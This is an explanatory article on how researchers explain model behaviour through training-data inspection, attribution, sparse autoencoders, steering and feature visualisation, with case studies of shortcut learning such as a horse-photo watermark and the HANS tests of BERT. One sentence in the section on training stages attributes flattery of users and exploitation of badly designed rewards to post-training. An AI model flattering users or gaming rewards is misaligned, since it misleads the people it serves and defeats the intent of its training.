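# What dataset inspection and feature visualisation reveal about model behaviour, and what they leave unexplained

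## Looking at the data and looking at the features: what each method does

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetical steps. Engineers choose the general form of the arithmetic and a procedure for adjusting it to examples, rather than writing out the rules themselves, and the resulting program sometimes does things they neither intended nor expected. An image classifier may recognise horses by a watermark, or a chatbot may start to mention goblins throughout its answers. Researchers commonly try to explain such behaviour in one of two ways. In dataset inspection, they read, search, count or score the training data to find what could have caused it. Alternatively, they examine what the network's internal quantities respond to. The best-known technique for this is feature visualisation,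 which creates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. A good result from inspecting the data may leave the network's internals unexplored, and vice versa.

### How training shapes a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which combines the incoming numbers according to its weights. The intermediate numbers are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input. A neuron is one position in a layer and has one activation. A "unit" is any single internal quantity that researchers can study, such as a neuron or a channel. In an image network, a channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture.

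During training, the computer compares the network's output for an example with the desired output and expresses the error as a number, the loss. It then works out the gradient, which states for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the step for a training example z as

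θ → θ − η∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula separates a regularity that the engineers care about from one that crept into the data by chance. Either will do if it lowers the loss. An artifact is an accidental regularity, in the data or in the training process, that a model picks up and that shapes its outputs.

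Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a language model as something that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the possible next tokens. To write a passage, the computer draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers usually train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

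The later stages of training matter a good deal to anyone looking for the causes of a model's behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose systems come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Barez and colleagues trace flattery of users and the exploitation of badly designed rewards mainly to these stages. A search of the pretraining text for the origin of such behaviour may therefore find nothing, because the cause was a few thousand sample answers or a reward from later training.

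### Inspecting the data

The simplest form of dataset inspection is to search for a word and count how often it occurs. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents a platform built on these two operations. Researchers can use it to count duplicates, find the most common word sequences, measure the amount of toxic language, or find documents that contain questions from a test. Modern training sets are so large that searching them quickly is difficult. *Infini-gram* (2024) solves this problem with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. With this index, a computer can count a phrase of any length in trillions of tokens, and find every place where it occurs, in under 20 milliseconds on average.

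*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) helps when a researcher has an odd output but does not know which phrase to look up. The tool takes a model's answer and returns the longest stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data, along with the documents that contain them. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, it finds stretches about her birth and her win at the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. Barez and colleagues point out that the method suits remembered facts much better than translation, poetry or reasoning, where matching fragments do not explain how the model combined them.

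Many properties have no tell-tale wording. To find texts that are sarcastic, or that would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers use a classifier, a model that assigns each document a label or a score. In similarity search, they turn each document into a list of numbers and retrieve the documents whose lists are closest to the list for the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes these numbers from the model's own internal representation, with the warning "Similarity not causation." A document that the model never saw in training could score just as highly, since the comparison depends only on how the finished model represents the two texts.

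Training data attribution tries to measure the influence of training examples on a model's predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames this as a counterfactual question about how a prediction would change if a particular training example were different or absent. Answering it directly would require deleting each example in turn and retraining the model from scratch each time, which is infeasible for a large model. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides the practical substitutes into methods that retrain on subsets of the data and methods that estimate the effect from gradients. In datamodels, a retraining method, researchers train many models on random subsets and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples included. Each example's coefficient is its score. Influence functions, a gradient method, estimate how the prediction would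 change if one example counted slightly more in training.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in another gradient method, TracIn, because it follows from the training step above. A step on a training example z changes the loss on some test input by roughly

−η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

where the dot means that one multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. If the two gradients point the same way, the step that reduced the error on z reduced it on the test input as well. TracIn adds up these products, each multiplied by its learning rate, over copies of the model saved at different moments of training. A high total marks an example that pushed the model towards the output in question.

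All attribution methods take a model, its training examples and some behaviour expressed as a number, and give each example a score. What the scores measure depends on the method. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that examples seen late in training have a larger effect on the finished model. A method that assumes the data is reshuffled and the model retrained therefore measures something different from one that holds the actual training run fixed, and researchers often confuse the two.

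### Displaying units and features

Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary input and alters it step by step to raise a unit's activation. The result is an artificial input, usually a picture. Alternatively, researchers can run an existing dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on each item, and show the items with the highest values, called the top-activating examples. These examples are real, but they show only the upper extreme of what the unit does, and only for the chosen dataset.

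Both techniques work best when a unit responds to one recognisable thing. Many neurons do not, and researchers have repeatedly found some that respond strongly to several unrelated subjects. Researchers have therefore largely turned from neurons to features. The activations at one place in a model form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for something recognisable, and it corresponds to a fixed mixture of many neurons. Models may represent concepts by such directions and fit in more of them than the space has dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe both hypotheses as useful but unproven.

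The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the usual tool for finding features in bulk. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activity of the first, and it rewrites that activity as a sum:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Here h is the model's activity at one place for one input, each f is a feature direction from a learned list, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. The list has several times as many features as h has dimensions, but nearly all the z's are zero for any given input. In versions that fix the number of active features in advance, researchers commonly allow between 32 and 150. Training penalises both the gap between h and the sum and the use of too many features at once.

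An SAE outputs unlabelled numbers, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of detectors whose labels are unknown. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a phrase that seems to cover them. This label is an inference from examples and can fail. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which a "refusal" feature, found in a model's activity on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. SAEs trained from different random starting values can also learn different features, so the features one SAE learns are not a definitive list of what a model represents.

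Researchers can test a feature's label by steering. While the model runs, they replace its activity h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α is a chosen strength, positive to add the feature and negative to subtract it. They then compare the outputs with those of the unmodified model. The direction need not come from an SAE. For refusals, researchers have taken the average activity on prompts that a model refuses, subtracted the average on matched prompts that it answers, and used the difference to make the model refuse more or less often. Barez and colleagues accept such results as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because the intervention may change several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

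Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, also argue that the usual check, steering one feature at one typical strength, covers only one cell in a much larger grid of possible tests. They found three features that looked dispensable when suppressed one at a time. Suppressing all three together reduced the model's output on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, while disturbances of the same size in random directions did no such damage.

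### The cause of a habit and the computation behind it

According to *ExPLAIND* (2025), explanations of model behaviour typically point to parts of the input, the training data, or components of the model. For odd outputs, the important distinction is between the last two. A training account identifies the data, rewards and learning rule that caused a behaviour. A generative mechanism is the computation inside the trained model that produces the output, described well enough to predict new cases. Biderman and colleagues complain that most research on model internals addresses "what computations does this model perform?" but not why those computations developed, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) finds the same imbalance. Data attribution has the opposite gap, since it traces behaviour to the data without describing what happens inside the network.

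Knowing which training data produced a behaviour doesn't always tell us what computation the model uses to produce it. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a language model on 5,000 old letters to customers. The clerk signed off with "Yours from the seaside" only in the 400 letters about refunds, and the model now sometimes does so too. The staff find the phrase in those letters and retrain the model without them, and the phrase disappears. They now know where the phrase came from. But the clerk also apologised in every refund letter and in no other, so the model could be using the phrase when a letter concerns a refund or when it contains an apology. Both rules fit all 5,000 letters. If a customer complains about a rude driver and doesn't ask for money, the reply will contain an apology but won't concern a refund, and the staff can't tell whether it will include the phrase. Someone who had worked out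 the model's computation could tell without reading any of the old letters.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules always gave the same answer on the million training strings: accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets, or accept if the brackets nest properly. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on further strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly. Some models accepted them, others rejected them, and a small group relied on the first bracket alone. All the models had been trained on the same strings, but they differed in depth, other settings, random starting weights and the order of the data.

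A complete record of training, including the settings and random numbers, determines the finished weights. But to predict from that record how the model will respond to a new string, one would have to rerun the training and test the resulting model on the string. That is an experiment on the model, and it doesn't make the model's computation any clearer.

Looking inside the model does not automatically settle the matter either. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention male doctors but no female doctors and no other men, and a neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine. On those data, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" describe the neuron equally well. Only the first description implies a bias, and telling which is right requires testing the neuron on kinds of sentences that the training data lack.

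### Three questions for an explanation

Three questions apply to both a watermark and an SAE feature: what did inspection find, which counterfactual test confirmed it, and what new behaviour does the finding fail to predict? These questions are close to the standard of Lee and colleagues, who want claims about model internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs, yet meets all three criteria.

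A finding should go no further than the evidence. A search may show that a phrase occurs in 400 letters, but the claim that the model got it from those letters is still a hypothesis. Similarly, an empty search of a model's features is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models in which researchers had planted the same habit at the same strength by different training methods. How well researchers could then detect the habit from the models' internals varied widely with the training method.

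In a counterfactual test, researchers change or remove the proposed cause and check whether the behaviour changes. If the proposed cause is in the data, they train the model again without it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an unusually large experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered versions. The filtered models did not acquire the knowledge. If the proposed cause is a feature, researchers steer it or switch it off. Retraining supports a claim about how training produced the behaviour, while steering supports a claim about the model's computation, so success with one test does not establish the other kind of claim. Removing data can also have side effects. In another experiment in the survey, deleting some people's personal details from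 the training data could increase a model's memorisation of the details that remained.

Prediction is the hardest of the three demands, and even a correct prediction can mislead. Li and colleagues could usually use attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives to each earlier token, to predict which models would follow the nesting rule. They examined these patterns only on ordinary strings, before any model was given a misleading one. Yet when they switched off the components that showed the pattern, they found that some had been working against the rule. The pattern was a reliable sign of the rule but did not implement it. A generative mechanism must describe a computation that produces the behaviour, and the description must predict what the model will do with the letter about the rude driver.

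## Shortcuts in labelled data: a watermark on horse photographs and give-away words in sentence pairs

If an accidental mark appears mostly on training photographs with one label, an image classifier may learn to respond to the mark instead of the object. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and reliance on it a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read the faces of his questioners and could not answer when he could not see them.

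### A photographer's tag

The best-known example in machine learning also concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It measures edge patterns across the picture, summarises them separately for eight areas, and uses a linear formula fitted to the labels to turn the summaries into a score for each kind of object. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

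To find out what each classifier was using, the researchers made relevance heatmaps, which colour every pixel by its share in the classifier's score. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score for "horse" and passes it back through the model one layer at a time:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to j's activation. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer divides the whole score among the pixels. Unlike feature visualisation, a heatmap is therefore about one decision on one existing picture.

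The network's heatmaps centred on the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. They suppose nobody had noticed the tags because people who check such pictures look at the animals.

They tested the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

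The tag appears on a fifth of the pictures, so it cannot explain all the classifier's success with horses. Since inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, the researchers developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis. They shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid, link it to the heatmaps most similar to it, and look for groups of heatmaps linked mostly to each other. They found four groups for horses. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

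The same analysis exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The padding was added during data preparation, so nobody could have found this shortcut by looking through the original photographs.

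Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only the Fisher vector classifier learned the tag. Its separate summaries for each area of the picture may have made a mark in the corner easy to single out, and the network may have already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrels. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. The two classifiers also learned from different editions of the collection, the network from the 2012 edition and the Fisher vector classifier from the 2007 one.

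### Does a heatmap show what the model relies on?

A heatmap might highlight a watermark only because it is bright and has sharp edges, even if the model does not use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained one group of neural networks on pictures in which 80 per cent of the dogs but only 20 per cent of the cats carried the watermark. For a second group, half the pictures of each animal carried it, so it gave no information about the label. They trained a third group on pictures without any watermark.

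The researchers then tested every group on all three kinds of picture. Each score below is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 50.

| Watermark during training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92 | 79 | 86 |
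| On half of each | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| None | 85 | 87 | 90 |

The first group's models lost 13 points when the watermark stopped indicating a dog, so they had relied on it. The second group's models did equally well in every test. If heatmaps show what a model relies on, they should have marked the watermark much more strongly for the first group than for the second.

Clark and colleagues compared models trained with an informative watermark, an uninformative one or none, using five attribution methods, including two variants of the one behind the horse finding. The methods hardly distinguished the three groups. In each group, a pixel in the watermark received on average about twice the importance of a typical pixel in the picture. In the same pictures without the watermark, that area received about average importance. Across the three groups, the presence of a watermark in the picture explained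 between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The watermark received the most importance in models trained without one. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar maps.

In another experiment, the researchers stored bright pixels as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones. The pictures stayed the same, and the retrained models were as accurate as before. But the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in every group under two of the five methods, and in two groups under a third.

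A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, since a model that does not use the watermark may give much the same heatmap. The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures, and the classifier's predictions changed. Their heatmaps for the two classifiers also differed on the same picture, which the watermark's visibility alone would not explain, but they used different propagation rules for the two, so the method may account for some of the difference. Clark and colleagues tested one standard network design with default settings and did not test a Fisher vector classifier. They found slightly more importance on the informative watermark with every method, so the training had some effect on the heatmaps.

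The conclusions drawn from the groups of heatmaps lose more support. If heatmaps largely follow the visible structure of a picture, similar heatmaps may simply come from similar pictures. The claim that the classifier uses hurdles to recognise horses is then a hypothesis that needs the kind of test the researchers ran on the tag and the filled-out borders.

### Words that give the label away

Shortcuts in text are harder to see, because each example can look normal. In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. SNLI's premises are image captions, while MultiNLI's come from many kinds of writing.

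Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, although the task should be impossible without the premise. The classifier used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. On SNLI it chose the right label 67.0 per cent of the time, against 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 per cent on text from the same genres as the training data and 52.3 per cent on other genres, against about 35 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

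To find the words responsible, the researchers compared how often each word occurs with each label and how often it would do so if words and labels were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

A word with a high value gives the label away. For contradictions, these words were mostly negations, such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In SNLI, "sleeping" also pointed to a contradiction, since it conflicts with almost any activity in a caption. So did "cat", probably because many of the captions describe dogs. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" indicated entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to add details that the premise left open, with words such as "tall", "sad" and "because". No single word accounts for much of the result. In MultiNLI, each of the five strongest give-away words for contradiction occurs in at most 7.6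 per cent of the contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues trace these habits to how the workers did the job. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and a quick way to write something that follows from it is to make it vaguer. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field", and both "animals" and "outdoors" resemble words on the list. The influence of the instructions is inferred from that resemblance, and testing it would require giving workers different instructions.

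The problem is common in such datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that received only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 72 per cent on SNLI and 88 per cent on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

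### From a cue in the data to a rule in the model

The hypothesis-only classifier shows that a model could use these words. A model that also receives the premise can lower its loss in other ways, and may use the give-away words heavily, slightly or not at all.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. Of the three full models they tested, the best scored 93.4 per cent on the easy pairs of SNLI and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, the corresponding scores were 87.6 and 64.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But easy pairs may also be easy for legitimate reasons. As the researchers point out, a dog really is an animal, and a model that has learned this will do well on a pair that uses the word "animal".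 The hard scores were also far above guessing, so the models must have used more than the give-away words.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead worked out rules that a model might have learned and wrote sentence pairs on which those rules fail. The simplest, the lexical overlap rule, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data they counted 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the rule and learn an exception for negation.

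The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The overlap rule also gives "entailment", because all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", and the hypothesis no longer follows. The rule still gives "entailment", because the premise contains the same words as before. The two premises therefore distinguish a model that understands the passive, which will change its answer, from one that follows the overlap rule.

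The researchers generated 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence patterns and called the set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Besides lexical overlap, it covers two narrower rules. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" wrongly entails "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete grammatical part of itself, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" wrongly entails "The artist slept". Each rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs that test it. HANS has a single label for "neutral" and "contradiction", so guessing scores 50 per cent.

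One of the models they tested was BERT, a Google language model that learns from a large body of text by filling in missing words. They had fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, and it scored 84 per cent on that dataset's own test. On HANS, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time where the rules work. Where the rules fail, it scored 16 per cent for lexical overlap, 4 per cent for unbroken stretches and 16 per cent for grammatical parts. Crowd workers got 76 per cent of a sample right, and did about equally well where the rules work and where they fail.

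Scores so far below chance are good evidence that the model had learned something close to these rules, but its answers did not always match them. On pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", BERT was right 39 per cent of the time, while a strict overlap rule would always be wrong. HANS tests only answers, so it cannot show what BERT computed when its answers departed from the rule.

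To test the effect of the training data, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs and retrained the models. BERT then scored close to 100 per cent on every part of HANS. This supports the claim that BERT had learned the rules because the original data contained too little evidence against them.

However, the added training pairs could create a new shortcut. In one variant, the researchers left certain patterns out of these pairs, including passive sentences with a true conclusion, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", followed by "The tourists supported the authors". BERT got all of these right before the extra training and none of them afterwards. The added pairs still included passive sentences with false conclusions, and the researchers suspect that BERT had learned to treat any conclusion from a passive sentence as false.

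### One hundred models from the same data

These results come from one BERT model per training set. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training pairs and settings. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and the random starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label.

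On MultiNLI's standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They all got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. The test therefore gave little reason to prefer one model to another.

On HANS, they differed widely on some patterns and very little on others. The table gives the scores for four patterns on which the overlap rule fails.

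| Premise and false conclusion | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

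All 100 models failed on the pattern in the last row, the one with the actor and the judge. A researcher who had counted the overlapping pairs in MultiNLI could have predicted this without knowing anything about the particular run. The same count would have predicted failure on the pattern in the first row, but the models' scores there ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The single BERT model in the earlier study scored 0 on the first-row pattern, and that result alone might have led someone to conclude that BERT trained on MultiNLI cannot tell who mentioned whom.

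The training data therefore support a firm prediction for some inputs and only a range for others. The bracket experiment of Li and colleagues showed something similar, but they had deliberately made their training data ambiguous and had varied the depth and other settings of their models. MultiNLI is an ordinary dataset, and changing the order of examples and a few starting weights was enough to make the models behave differently. Since all 100 models learned from the same 392,702 pairs, reading those pairs more closely would not show how a particular model treats "The artist mentioned the senators".

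McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences decide where a model ends up. In line with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that models that do well on the overlap pairs and models that fail on them lie in separate "basins", regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This helps to explain why two kinds of model exist, but not how either kind produces its answers.

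### How newer models do

In three new runs of ordinary fine-tuning reported in *UNMASK* (2026), BERT still averaged 9.5 per cent on the overlap pairs where the rule fails, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Of the training methods against shortcuts that the paper compares, the best one that kept BERT accurate on true conclusions raised the average to 55.5 per cent. Small modern models can also do poorly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a Google chat model with about a billion weights, scored 52.3 per cent on HANS as a whole, where always answering "entailment" would score 50.

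Large models do far better on related tests of deduction. GPT-5 judged 99.6 per cent of classic syllogisms correctly in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), although it gave wrong explanations for some of its correct verdicts. On a harder test with logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 0.23 for the older GPT-4o. Those leading models have all since had stronger successors. We therefore can't judge the best current models by failures like BERT's on the actor and the judge. But a model with high accuracy may still use give-away words when they are present.

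Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for such cues in eight large language models by removing words. Without its nouns, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A is not taking for any of her". A reader can no longer tell what the sentence is about, but the negation is still there. For each model, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing remained:

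R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on whole sentences − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33 per cent. A model that falls from 83 to 58 per cent keeps half its advantage over chance, so R is 50. On MultiNLI, the seven models that answered directly kept between 36 and 70 per cent of their advantage. They kept 14 to 29 per cent on Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on that dataset.

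The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which has been public for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were able to search publicly available pretraining text for two of the models. They found the premises of 21 per cent of the MultiNLI pairs, but 72 per cent of those in the first part of Adversarial NLI, where the models did worse without nouns. Once the words were removed, the models did no better on pairs whose premises appeared in the text than on other pairs.

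The researchers also made 368 new pairs from text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. All eight models kept more of their advantage on pairs in MultiNLI's style than on pairs without the best-known cues. When the researchers removed function words, such as negations, instead of nouns, the order reversed. This is strong evidence that the words themselves help the models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, showed a much smaller gap, keeping 43 per cent of its advantage on MultiNLI and 38 per cent on Adversarial NLI. However, the researchers tested it on only 400 pairs from each task.

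It is less clear how much the models use these cues in normal conditions. The test removes most of the meaning but still requires an answer, so a model given only "not" may reasonably guess "contradiction". The same model may give the word little weight when it has both complete sentences. HANS avoids this problem because its sentence pairs contain all the information needed to find the right answer.

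## Pictures optimised to excite a unit in an image classifier

Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a unit responds to in general, and heatmaps to explain single decisions. Some of the pictures produced by feature visualisation have been surprising, such as those of dumbbells with arms attached. Researchers disagree on how much these pictures reveal about a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

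### From noise to a picture

The procedure is called activation maximisation, and it swaps the roles of training: the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. It begins with random noise and runs the noise through the network as far as the chosen unit. It then works back from the unit to the pixels to find the gradient of the activation for each pixel value. It moves every pixel value a short way in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process with the altered picture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step, in slightly different notation, as

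x → x + η∇f(x)

where x stands for the pixel values, f(x) for the unit's activation and η for the size of the step. The training step has a minus sign because it lowers the loss, while this one raises the activation. The process climbs to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one.

The function f can be the activation of one neuron, the average activation of a channel across the picture, or the score for a label such as "banana". For labels, researchers usually maximise the score the network computes before it converts scores into probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that the easiest way to make one label more probable is often to make the others less likely, which need not produce a good picture of anything.

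In practice, researchers also restrict which pictures count as acceptable. They look for

x* = arg max [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where "arg max" means the picture x for which the expression in brackets is largest. R(x) is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural in some chosen respect, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Pixels can change by tiny amounts but tokens cannot, so researchers who study language models more often collect top-activating text, or adapt the method to optimise prompts.

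### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a penalty, the method produces a picture full of fine, high-contrast speckle that strongly excites the unit but looks like static to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that something recognisable tends to emerge if the process runs long enough, though the speckle still dominates. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer.

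Speckle can be so effective because the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 255, and a unit adds them up after multiplying half of them by 0.01 and the other half, scattered among them, by −0.01. Brightening a large visible patch does almost nothing, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. But if the computer raises every value in the positive half by 1 and lowers every value in the negative half by 1, the activation rises by 1,000, and nobody would notice the change in the picture. Real units are more complicated, but each step of the procedure treats the unit as a sum of this kind.

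The design of the network adds to the problem. Many image networks shrink the picture as it passes through the layers, for example by calculating values only at every second position. When the computer works back to the pixels, some receive more of the gradient than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the speckle. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same fine patterns from unconstrained optimisation, and uses the 2017 remedies to make pictures for directions in a network's activity.

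### What each constraint assumes

One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The penalty sums the differences between all pairs of neighbouring pixels, so it is large for speckle and small for a smooth surface. Blurring the picture after each step has a similar effect. Both methods favour pictures in which neighbouring pixels are alike, as they are in most of a typical photograph. But they also discourage sharp edges, which may be what a unit responds to.

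Another remedy is to move the picture about during the optimisation. Before each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly shifted it by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Speckle that depends on exact alignment loses its effect after these changes, while a shape such as a dog's snout keeps its effect. However, if a unit did respond to a precise arrangement of pixels, the changes would tend to hide that.

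The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior. Researchers train a second network, a generator, to turn lists of numbers into pictures that resemble real photographs. They then optimise the list of numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate picture comes from the generator. It is then hard to tell which parts of the result come from the classifier and which from the generator. A generator trained on photographs in which an arm always holds the dumbbell might add an arm even if the classifier ignored arms.

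Two scholars of visual media have turned this difficulty into a general objection. They argue that the more legible the constraints make a picture to people, the further it gets from how the network itself represents the visual world. On this view, feature visualisations are illustrations that translate something non-visual into human terms, and should not be treated as photographs of what happens inside the network.

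A picture's clarity is no evidence that it faithfully shows what the unit responds to, but an unconstrained picture is not necessarily the most faithful either. A unit may respond strongly to speckle that no camera produces, and someone studying how the network handles photographs has good reason to exclude that speckle. The appropriate constraints depend on which inputs one wants to understand, and the choice always affects the resulting picture.

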